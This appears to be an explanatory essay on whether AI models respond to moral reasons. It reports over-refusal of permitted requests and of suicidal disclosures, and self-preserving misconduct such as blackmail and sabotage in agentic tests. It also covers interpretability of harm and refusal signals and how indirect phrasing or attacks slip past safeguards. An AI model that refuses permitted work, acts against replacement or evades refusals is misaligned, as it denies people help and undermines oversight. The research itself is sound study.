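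Both defences are strongest when helping the wrong person would be dangerous. In 57.4 per cent of the cases with bad rules, an automated check found that a useful answer would require dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge of cybersecurity or weapons. But in the remaining cases the models still refused 59.6 per cent of the time. Even if a user has invented an absurd homeowners' association rule, it is hard to see what harm would justify refusing more often than not when the answer contains nothing dangerous.

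This does not fully rule out the defences. If the check flagged too many cases as dangerous, those it passed may have been unusually trivial, and a developer can have reasons other than danger, such as legal exposure. But given the 59.6 per cent figure, dangerous content cannot explain most of the pattern. The gap between bad rules and controls was also larger in the cases that passed the check, at 33.3 points, than in those where the answer required dangerous knowledge, at 9.2. We would expect this of a system that treats danger as a separate reason, since a dangerous answer gives it grounds to refuse whether or not the rule is just. The overall gap of 20 points therefore somewhat understates how responsive the models are to the quality of a rule when there is no other reason to refuse.

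Every test consisted of a single message, but people often respond to a reason only after someone has addressed their concerns. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (Lazar) describes how one of the study's authors asked two AI systems to help him find forum posts by people who wanted to get around unjust rules. OpenAI's Codex simply refused. Claude was reluctant but explained why, and was reassured when he addressed its concerns. This is one person's experience, but a test that stopped after the first reply would have counted the two systems as equally unresponsive to reasons.

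### Testing for moral competence

Pattison and colleagues varied one kind of reason, but in 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for evaluating how models respond to moral reasons in general. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the roadmap, told UAB Reporter (2026) that a system which makes predictions without responding to the relevant reasons is not competent, and he does not think current systems are competent.

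*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the three difficulties identified in the roadmap. It is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Moral questions also involve many interacting considerations, along with irrelevant ones. And a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a stable one of its own. Haas and colleagues recommend addressing the first difficulty with cases that models are unlikely to have met, and the second by changing relevant and irrelevant features separately. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

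Few earlier evaluations did this well. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025. All but one asked models for moral verdicts, and almost all used cases from which the researchers had removed most irrelevant details. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. The clinic's assistant needs that ability whenever a file refers to a letter that nobody has scanned.

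*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether irrelevant material makes a difference. Six language models and members of the public were asked to say what mattered morally in a scenario, how much each feature mattered and why, what conclusion followed, and what further information would help. Nearly 600 people then compared the answers in pairs. On 12 scenarios from earlier research, none of the models did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and several did better. The researchers then used 12 new scenarios that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details and left out morally loaded words. On these, three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered, though none did worse at connecting features to reasons or reaching a conclusion.

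The drop was modest. The worst result, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, implies that raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 41 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer to each scenario. The models may have seen the older scenarios in training, so unfamiliarity with the new ones may explain part of the drop. Still, a clinic's files resemble the new scenarios much more than the old ones.

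More recent models seem to be less affected by distraction. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, kept the moral features of 1,000 cases fixed and added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated conversations. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the additions, and a program scored how similar the lists were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. The averages were between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The number of features on a list often changed, but apparently not what the list was about.

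That is the second half of the engineer's test, and a system can pass it without responding to anything. The researchers point out that a model that wrote the same generic list for every case would get a perfect score. Writing a list is also different from acting on it. Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognize and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and thinks a system can have either without the other.

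Models' moral judgments can change even when the morally relevant facts stay the same. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) introduced the emotional stories that Kilov, Guyot and colleagues later used, and found that they could shift models' moral judgments by over 30 per cent. This result may be compatible with theirs, since a model could list the same considerations each time but weigh them differently after reading something upsetting. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to affect models' answers.

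A label is clearly not a moral reason, but other changes are harder to classify. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment that keeps the physical consequences of breaking a rule the same but adds a vivid description, such as terrified screams, of the suffering that breaking it would relieve. If a model's answers then favour breaking the rule more often, observers could disagree about whether the description distracted the model or helped it give the suffering its proper weight. Anyone running the test has to decide beforehand which features are reasons, because the results cannot show this.

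How researchers ask the question also affects what models seem able to recognize. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reexamined a study in which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Three leading models covered 68 to 72 per cent of these points when they wrote an analysis, but 84 to 89 per cent when Zhu and Lazar asked them to write such a list themselves. The models could evidently produce considerations that they left out of their analyses. But four much smaller models covered 81 to 86 per cent when asked for lists, which suggests that listing many considerations is easy and does little to distinguish competent systems from others. The assistant has to detect a withdrawal while carrying out a request, without being asked to list considerations.

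Haas had worked on a different kind of test a few years earlier, described in *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023). It kept the reason for helping the same but made helping more demanding. In a simulated world, a tall agent could pick fruit from trees for a short agent that couldn't reach it. The researchers widened a desert between two patches of fruit so that helping took longer. Agents trained with rewards for the other's success kept helping across wider deserts than more self-interested agents did. The researchers noted that an agent might persist at any activity, however demanding, so the test also needs a morally neutral activity that the agent gives up when it becomes too demanding. This test measures how much it takes to stop a response, whereas the examples of the engineer's second signature and the lawyer's letter concern how much it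 takes to start one.

### Whether stated reasons match behaviour

When the assistant refuses to send a file, it can explain why. If it mentions the withdrawal, its explanation implies that it would have sent the file had there been no withdrawal, and perhaps that the insurer's name or the time of day made no difference. The engineer can test those implications just as she tests the refusal.

*Before Normative and Moral Alignment* describes an audit of this kind. Before predicting loan defaults or assessing applications for admission, each language model drew a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show which factors influence which others. An arrow from income to default, for example, commits the model to using income in its prediction, while a factor with no path to default should make no difference. The auditors treated each graph as a public contract and later checked whether the model's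 predictions kept to it when the graph was not shown, allowing for ordinary variation between runs.

The predictions often broke the contract. Using a larger model or reminding a model of its graph did not ensure that the predictions followed the graph. Even accurate predictions can break the contract, because a model can predict defaults well using a factor that its graph rules out. The audit also separates whether a stated reason is a good one from whether it guides the model. If a graph gives weight to an applicant's postcode and the predictions follow it, critics at least know what to object to. But when the predictions ignore a fair-looking graph, we can't learn from the graph how the model treats applicants.

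A decision can also agree with a stated reason without depending on it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests for this by having a model write down an intermediate structure, such as a completed checklist, before it decides. The researchers check whether the decision follows from the checklist, then change the checklist and ask again. Suppose the assistant writes "consent in force: no" and refuses, and the engineer then changes the entry to "yes". If the assistant still refuses, it was probably relying on something else in the file, although it might have noticed that the new entry was wrong. To use invented figures, suppose the first decision fits the original checklist in 90 of 100 cases, but the second decision fits the altered checklist in only 55 of those 90. In the other 35, the assistant looked consistent at first but did not follow the change.

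Even this test can overstate how much a model's written reasoning affects its answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compares editing the text of a reasoning step with changing the activations at the point where the model wrote it, and reports that editing the text makes the answer seem more dependent on the step than it is. In the weaker of its two models, the written reasoning became more like a commentary as the tasks got harder. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) likewise finds that a model's behaviour can be a misleading guide to whether its answer relies on the reasoning before it.

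### Different processes behind the same answers

Suppose a model tells a tenant that her landlord's rule is plainly unfair, explains why, and then declines to help her get around it. The model may have registered the unfairness, but with too little influence on its response to prevent a refusal. Or the mention of rule-breaking may have been enough to cause the refusal, and the model may have remarked on the unfairness only because sympathetic refusals in its training data contained similar remarks. If the rule were made more and more unfair, the model might eventually help, which would favour the first explanation. But if it kept refusing, both explanations would still be possible.

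We know even less when a model refuses without discussing the rule. In about 328 of every 1,000 requests to break bad rules, the models refused and the judge found no discussion of the rule's defect. The models may not have registered the defect, or they may have registered it and not mentioned it. The first would be a failure of receptivity and the second a failure of reactivity. The difference matters for correcting a model, because training it to notice unfair rules will not help if it already notices them.

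A large gap leaves a similar doubt, because the assistant may be following some other feature that accompanied the withdrawal in every file the engineer tried, however many stamps, phrases and page numbers she varied. More varied files make this less likely but can't rule it out. She also can't learn from any collection of files what would happen if the assistant registered a withdrawal that wasn't there. She would have to change the activations while leaving the file as it is to find that out.

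## What happens inside a model between detecting harm and refusing

If the engineer made the assistant register a withdrawal of consent that wasn't in the file, and it then refused to send the records, she would know that this internal state can cause a refusal. Researchers have run similar experiments with harmful requests to find out whether a model that detects harm refuses because of what it has detected.

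### Probes, interventions and circuits

Most of this work involves looking for directions, like the ones that mark statements as true or false. The simplest way to find one is to subtract one set of average activations from another. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (5, 2) for files with a withdrawal and (1, 2) for files without one. The difference, (4, 0), is a candidate direction for registering withdrawals. If the averages are (3, 6) when the assistant is about to refuse and (3, 1) when it is about to comply, the direction for refusal is (0, 5). These two directions are at right angles, so moving the activations along one doesn't change the reading along the other. Researchers report the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

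A probe that reads the first direction shows that information about withdrawals is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. The activations presumably also differ between long and short files, whether or not length affects the answer.

To test whether the model uses the state, the engineer has to change the state and see whether the answer changes. She can add the direction to the activations, or copy in activations from a run on another file. She should also try a random direction of the same size, since any large disturbance might change an answer. Even then, she learns only that the state can affect the output when someone changes it, perhaps by more than it would ever change without intervention.

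To trace the circuit through which the state affects the output, researchers estimate how much each part of the network contributes to the probability of a refusal, then intervene on the parts that seem to matter.

The engineer can show that a refusal varied with the withdrawal just by changing the files. To show that the assistant refused because it registered the withdrawal, she needs a probe that tracks the withdrawal rather than the stamp, and an intervention on the state the probe reads. She doesn't need to know the circuit, just as doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain long before they knew how. But if the assistant registers a withdrawal and sends the file anyway, she can find where the signal stopped only by tracing the circuit. To claim that the assistant treated the withdrawal as a reason, she would also need to show that the state interacts suitably with other states, such as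 one that registers a court order.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. They could make models refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones by intervening on that direction. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports that later researchers found several directions that control refusal. It was also unclear whether the original direction represented harm, refusal or a mixture of the two, because researchers usually found it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and models refuse most harmful requests.

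In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied cases where chat models accept harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, using three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input, which comes slightly later because chat software adds markers after the request. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests were similar whether the model would accept or refuse them, and the same was true of harmless requests. At the end of the input, activations grouped mainly by whether the model was about to refuse.

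The researchers then tested the effect of adding each direction. They gave the model a harmless instruction, such as one about how to "kill the lights" in a room, and asked whether it could cause harm. The model was supposed to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Adding the harm direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the harm direction affects the model's judgment of harm. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't, because "No" is also a word used to refuse, and the refusal direction might have made that answer more likely whatever the model's judgment.

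The harm signal can also cause refusals. In Llama 3, adding the harm direction at the most effective layer made the model refuse 94 per cent of harmless requests. The effect was much weaker in the other two models.

Later work suggests that the separation is less clear. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B the two directions are closely aligned in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones, so whether they count as separate depends partly on the layer. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also distinguishes the ability to refuse harmful requests from the ability to write harmful text, since impairing either left the other intact. After researchers removed weights involved in writing harmful text, models refused even when asked only to explain or detect harm, which suggests that some refusals are a fallback and not a response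 to detected harm.

### Two ways to fail

In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, a model fails in receptivity if it has no harm signal when a request is harmful, and in reactivity if it has the signal but complies anyway. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harm signal and tested it on requests that the models had handled wrongly, so their results give a rough idea of how common each failure is.

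| Model | Harmful requests the model accepted: detector classified as harmful | Harmless requests the model refused: detector classified as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.9% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.6% | 91.6% |

Llama 2 had nearly always detected the harm in the harmful requests it accepted, so its failures were mostly failures of reactivity. In the other two models, the detector missed between 41 and 45 per cent of the harmful requests they accepted, which suggests that failures of receptivity were almost as common as failures of reactivity. The exact shares depend on the detector's threshold for classifying a request as harmful.

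The last column shows a different mistake, refusing harmless requests. Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options to maximise my money", presumably because of the word "strangle". In most refusals like this one, the harm signal correctly marked the request as harmless. There was no reason against answering for the model to overlook, and whatever caused the refusal bypassed the harm signal.

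Zhao and colleagues also found both kinds of failure in attacks on the models' safeguards. Some attacks lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high, while others could lower the harm signal too. Zhang and colleagues point out that the remedy is to repair the harm signal's connection to refusal if the signal is intact, and to use more or better safety data if it is damaged. Zhang's team tried to determine from the models' internals which problem their disguised requests had caused, but withdrew that analysis.

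### The same harm signal in six languages

Multilingual models often refuse a harmful request in English but comply with the same request in a less widely used language. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found that the model Qwen3-30B-A3B complied with 7 per cent of harmful requests in English and an average of 28 per cent in Indian languages. They studied the causes mainly in another model, Sarvam-30B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

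Researchers computed a harm direction for English and for each of five Indian languages, using 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one. In the middle of the network, the directions were nearly the same in every language, with an average cosine of 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. But the change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 in any layer.

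Detected harm can still affect refusal, because later layers of a network can convert movement along one direction into movement along another. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction to a middle layer once, the extra push toward refusal faded within about two layers. When they added it again at every token the model wrote, the model refused 65 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously complied with, and only 4 per cent of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size changed about 13 per cent of the responses to harmful requests. In this model, detected harm seems to lead to refusal gradually, as the model writes.

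They also found that, in the model's last layer, one component pushes toward refusal and another pushes against it. Halving the strength of the opposing component made the model refuse 54 per cent of the harmful requests it had complied with, with little loss of fluency. But when they edited only the parts of that component singled out by their estimates, refusals did not rise above their usual 3 per cent. This was a weak test, since most of the outputs ended before it was clear whether the model would refuse or comply. Still, the evidence for the component's role is much stronger than the evidence for the role of any part within it.

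Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages is not a failure to detect harm, but their evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for a shared harm direction. In English, the difference between harmful and harmless requests was 1.5 to 1.7 times as large as in the other languages, and probes were about 7 percentage points more accurate. Strengthening the harm signal restored refusals, as expected if it had been too faint. The best evidence for a later fault comes from the model's "experts", small sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens. The experts most closely associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages in the middle of the network (0.43 on a scale where 1 means the same experts) but hardly at all at the end (0.03).

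Receptivity and reactivity can be hard to tell apart when a signal comes in degrees. Suppose a refusal requires a harm signal of 30, and a request in Tamil produces one of 25. The model's failure to refuse could mean that the signal is too weak or that the later layers' threshold is too high. Comparing the request with its English version doesn't settle which explanation is right, because both the signal and the threshold may differ between the two versions.

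### Endorsing a claim and refusing to write it

Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, tested whether refusal follows the meaning of a finished message. They wrote harmful claims, such as stereotypes about a group, in three versions. One stated the claim outright, one raised it without endorsing it, and one endorsed it indirectly, so that the whole message meant the same as the outright version. They first asked OpenAI's image generator gpt-image-2 to show the messages on signs, using 300 cases in which the outright version had already failed to produce an image. When they retested these cases, the generator produced images for 16.3 per cent of the outright versions and 43.3 per cent of the indirect ones. Of the 130 images from indirect versions, 124 endorsed the claim.

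Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect that generator, so the researchers tested Qwen3.5-VL-27B, whose activations they could read. It refused 29.6 per cent of the outright statements, 8.3 per cent of the versions without endorsement and 19.4 per cent of the indirect endorsements. In 13 cases it refused only the outright statement, and in all 13 its response to the indirect version explicitly endorsed the claim. These results show that a model can produce an endorsement it would have refused if the user had asked for it more directly, but they don't show that the model believed the claims.

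The same study illustrates why a probe isn't enough. A simple classifier could tell the three versions apart almost perfectly at all 64 of the model's layers, so information about the wording was present long before the activations began to predict refusal reliably, at around layer 31. Xu and colleagues then replaced some of the activations for the indirect version at layer 52 with those for the outright statement, and the model refused in 12 of the 13 cases. That result alone shows only that those activations contained whatever determined whether the model refused. They learned more by splitting the difference between the two sets of activations into two parts. The part that matched the effect of withholding the endorsement restored refusal in 11 cases, and the remainder restored it in none.

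Withholding endorsement of the claim lowered the refusal signal. In 105 further samples, endorsing the claim indirectly reversed 63 per cent of that drop, so the earlier wording still had some effect on refusal after the meaning had been restored. An assistant with this defect might refuse to send a patient's file when a staff member asks plainly, but send it when the staff member makes the same request indirectly.

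### Disclosures of suicidal thoughts

Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is usually expressing distress, not asking for help in causing harm. Refusing to engage may leave them without support. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models posts from three collections of such disclosures. Phi-4-mini declined or deflected between 20.9 and 28.4 per cent of the posts, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 8B between 9.5 and 18.9 per cent. Most of the other models rarely did.

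To find out why, the researchers computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. Given one disclosure that a model had refused and one that it had engaged with, they could use this direction to identify the refused one 88 to 93 per cent of the time for Llama and 73 to 90 per cent for Phi-4-mini. When they suppressed the direction, explicit refusals of disclosures fell below 1 per cent in both models, while suppressing a random direction had much less effect. A mechanism that responds to harmful requests therefore also contributes to refusing people in distress.

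Goel and colleagues do not conclude that the models mistake disclosures for harmful requests. This caution seems right, because they took the direction from the last token of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found that models mainly encode refusal. Disclosures and harmful requests may lead to refusal through different processes that converge before that token.

Suppressing the direction removed refusals, but in five of six comparisons it increased the share of replies in which an AI judge found at least one problem, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. For Llama's replies to posts from Reddit, the share rose from 48.2 to 71.9 per cent. Instructions written with clinicians reduced both refusals and problems. When the researchers reversed only the instructions' effect on the refusal signal in Phi-4-mini, refusals of the Reddit posts rose from 1.7 to 10.5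 per cent, but only 3.7 per cent of replies had a problem, compared with 44.7 per cent without the instructions. The instructions had evidently changed much more than whether the model refused.

These results show a limit of using refusal to measure reactivity. When a person discloses distress, the model has reason to acknowledge it and help them find support. A model that refuses doesn't do what this reason favours, and neither does one that answers carelessly.

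### Whether the harm signal tracks the reason

A missing harm signal is a failure of receptivity only if the signal tracks harm itself, rather than words or topics that often accompany it. The signal usually marked requests with violent-sounding words, like the one about strangling options, as harmless, which suggests that it doesn't merely respond to such words. But Zhao and colleagues also found that the harm direction varies with the kind of harm. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, while the corresponding figure for refusal was 0.89. Models may have several related harm signals, each suited to certain kinds of request, and a breach of a patient's consent might not produce any of them strongly.

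In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied how much of a model's moral information affects its refusals. The main experiment used OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion weights, and a small set of directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. For 42 pairs of matched requests, Reblitz-Richardson swapped more and more of this moral information between the two requests. Swapping more of it changed the model's moral judgments more, but the effect on refusals levelled off at what swapping the harm direction alone could produce. About three quarters of what drove the refusals lay outside the moral information.

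An assistant like this might correctly judge, if asked, that sending the records would wrong the patient, yet still send them because nothing in the request resembles the harms it learned to refuse. The finding would also help explain blind refusal, in which models often discuss the injustice of a rule but still won't help anyone break it. But Pattison and colleagues tested different models, and the pattern doesn't hold in every model. In Llama, refusals depended on broader moral content. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, they depended on harm, but the model's written reasoning could change the outcome in either direction.

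Khindkar and Povarova ran an experiment close to the one the engineer imagined. They added a harm direction to Gemma 2 9B while it responded to questions about its own instructions, which it normally declines to reveal. The model still refused, but it now tended to call the request harmful. Words about harm and danger rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 when the researchers added a random direction. In another experiment, they strengthened harm-related features while the model responded to 50 harmless questions, and it refused eight of them. For example, it declined to explain how to learn Spanish, saying that learning a language is potentially dangerous.

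The experiments were small, and the first used only ten questions, but they show that a harm signal can produce both a refusal and a stated justification when there is no harm. "It refused because it registered harm" can therefore correctly describe what caused the refusal even when the request was harmless. The engineer has to check separately whether the signal was accurate.

### How far the tools reach

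Some of these measurements are easy to overinterpret. In a layer with thousands of activations, unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Reblitz-Richardson puts the cosine expected by chance in OLMo-3 at about 0.012. A cosine near zero between harm and refusal is therefore what we would expect of two unrelated directions, and is not evidence that the network actively keeps them apart. At the token just before the answer, by contrast, the activations vary in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. A test for moral content there gave directions known to be moral lower scores than chance alone could produce, so it could not have shown that moral content was missing.

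A direction's name is also only a researcher's interpretation of the difference between two sets of prompts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers thought represented God but that might also respond to vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Different teams who mapped the same model this way reported different results.

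Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain completely how the company's models work internally. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift toward work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their text may reveal less about why they acted. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

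Other researchers are more hopeful about complete explanations. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on recent work at the company Goodfire, quotes Nick Cammarata's preliminary estimate that about 90 per cent of the neuron responses in one language model serve a single main function. The commentary describes the work as important but some reactions to it as overblown. Even if the estimate is right, we can't tell whether a neuron made the difference to a particular refusal just by knowing what it usually responds to.

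Most of the experiments on harm and refusal used models with 30 billion weights or fewer, and Zhao and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to larger ones. If the clinic's assistant runs on a company's private model, an engineer there can change the file as often as she likes, but she cannot run any of these tests because she has no access to the activations.

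## Whose reasons a trained system responds to

Suppose the engineer got access to the activations and found that the clinic's assistant refuses because it registers withdrawals of consent. A critic could still deny that the assistant responds to a reason of its own. Its developers thought consent matters and trained it to refuse when consent is missing, so its refusals carry out their judgment, as a lock carries out the judgment of whoever fitted it. Semler's point about raters who might have preferred sexist jokes is a version of this objection.

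The reasons behind the training explain the assistant's tendency, as with the cuckoo's habit of pushing out eggs, but they don't explain why it held back this file and sent the next one. That depends on what the two files contain. A clerk whose manager taught her to check for consent is in the same position, and nobody concludes that only the manager responds when consent is withdrawn. But the objection is stronger if the developers worked out the right answer for hundreds of kinds of file and the assistant merely finds the closest match, because the developers would then have done most of the responding in advance.

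### Tracking human reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) treat dependence on human reasons as a goal. They were writing about weapons that choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted Fischer and Ravizza's theory by including more in the mechanism that leads to a person's action. When a commander acts through a drone, the drone is part of that mechanism, so one can ask whether the whole mechanism responds to reasons.

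They set two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and with the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition, which replaces the ownership requirement, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold her to account for its behaviour.

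Neither condition requires the machine to believe anything. The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which says that you know a player won Wimbledon only if you would not have believed it if he had lost. A targeting system tracks the presence of children if it reports them when they are there and would not report them otherwise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare tracking to the way mercury follows the temperature, so their account doesn't depend on the system having beliefs, although they write that it would "believe" children are present. The tracing condition requires understanding, but only from people.

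On this account, the clinic could improve its control without changing the assistant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists might stay under control if it has separate lanes. Similarly, if the clinic made sure that every withdrawal, and nothing else, carried the "REVOKED" stamp, an assistant that followed only the stamp would do what the clinic's reasons require. The arrangement as a whole would respond to withdrawals, even though the network by itself would not.

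Tracing can fail even when everyone means well, if no one both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. The assistant's developers may know that it misses handwritten notes but leave the responsibility to the clinic. The clinic's privacy officer may accept that responsibility but think the assistant reads everything.

A system can also meet both conditions and still behave badly. In one example, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, because she wants the military advantage. The weapon tracks her reasons, and she is to blame for the attack.

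Veluwenkamp (2022) thinks this framework needs to specify which kind of reason a system should track. Other researchers had taken these reasons to be people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. But an addict also acts on motivating reasons while failing to respond to the normative reasons to stop. A theory that appeals to people because it builds on Fischer and Ravizza should therefore require systems to track normative reasons.

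Veluwenkamp then points out that on some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all reasons are agent-neutral, so whatever is a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If so, no reason belongs to the operator but not the designer, and finding out which reasons a system tracks can't tell us who is responsible for it. He would use the tracing condition to determine that instead.

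The same point weakens the critic's objection to the assistant. If a patient's withdrawal is a reason not to send her file, it may be a reason for anyone who could send it, and so no more the developers' reason than the assistant's. Some reasons are less widely shared. For example, only the clinic promised the patient confidentiality, and it is debatable whether its software is bound by that promise. But the critic's contrast works best for motivating reasons, and an assistant without beliefs may have none. The rest of the objection is about whether the developers detect the reason during training or the system detects it when the file arrives.

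### Right answers in cases nobody trained

Cases that the developers never considered can help settle whose reasons the assistant responds to. Suppose they trained it on withdrawals by letter, email and telephone. It then receives the file of a patient whose mother signed the consent form three years ago. The patient turned eighteen last week, and under the clinic's rules a parent's consent lapses at eighteen. If the assistant holds back her file but sends the file of a patient who is still seventeen, no developer's judgment about such cases explains the difference.

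It is hard to be sure that a case is new to a language model, because the pretraining text may have included something like it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, avoided the most obvious form of this problem by using Claude models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the test. The test places a model in fictional situations where it could advance its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22 per cent of the time on average. The researchers trained copies of it further in different ways and tested them again.

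| Further training | Tokens of training data | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the test, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Situations like the test, right action with ethical deliberation | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

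The data in the second row came from about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant never took the opportunity to misbehave, yet training on them helped only a little. For the third row, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its responses, such as to think carefully about its role and oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. The model again acted correctly, but it more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of ignoring the opportunity to misbehave.

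This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the deliberation, because the new responses generated under the extra instructions may have differed in other ways. A stricter experiment would remove the deliberation from the better responses and leave the rest unchanged. The model's private reasoning was also switched off in this data, so the deliberation was part of the reply a user would see. The training may therefore have taught the model to write good explanations without making its choices depend on them.

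The advice data is more impressive because it is so unlike the test. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma and could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, while the model only gives advice. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent. Practice in giving ethical advice was therefore not enough, and the content of the advice mattered a great deal.

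Success on a test that resembles the training data is much weaker evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on situations like those in the test.

### The same behaviour, different reasons

Correct examples may fit several reasons at once. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote two specifications of how a model should behave. Both included the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by the value of affordable things and the other by the value of American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents discussing the first specification and another on documents discussing the second, then fine-tuned both on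 identical conversations about cheese. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions.

Both models saw the same cheese conversations, so the conversations can't explain this difference. The reason stated in the documents for a preference influenced how the model extended it to new subjects. This is evidence against the view that the system only matches new cases to old answers. But it also partly supports the critic, because each model generalized according to the value the researchers had chosen for it.

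Li and colleagues say they want models to do "the right thing for the right reasons". They tried their method on a test in which a model managing a company's email learns that it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent this. Their specification explained, among other things, how fear of termination can distort judgment. They fine-tuned only on short conversations.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
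|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

These rates of misconduct depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. As the researchers increased it from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B's rate fell to almost zero with the written reasoning alone. For that model, explaining the reasons in advance may have been a quicker way to the same behaviour, although a harder test might show a difference between the two methods again.

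They also compared three versions of a specification: one with five bare rules, one that explained the value behind each rule, and one as long as the second but with more detailed rules instead of explanations. Explanations and detailed rules both reduced misconduct, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a safety rule as an excuse for harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20 per cent with bare rules to 12 per cent with detailed rules and 2 per cent with explanations. This is roughly what one would hope for from a system that responds to the point of a rule, but detailed rules also helped, so better generalization doesn't always require stating the reason.

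### What generalization can prove

When a model behaves well in situations unlike its training, something those situations share with the training must be affecting its output, but that shared feature may not be the reason for behaving well. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research if the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and an AI's name is no reason for or against sabotage. Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar situations the model tends to act like the AIs in its pretraining stories. They also found that training on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, even though the stories were not about blackmail or anything like the test.

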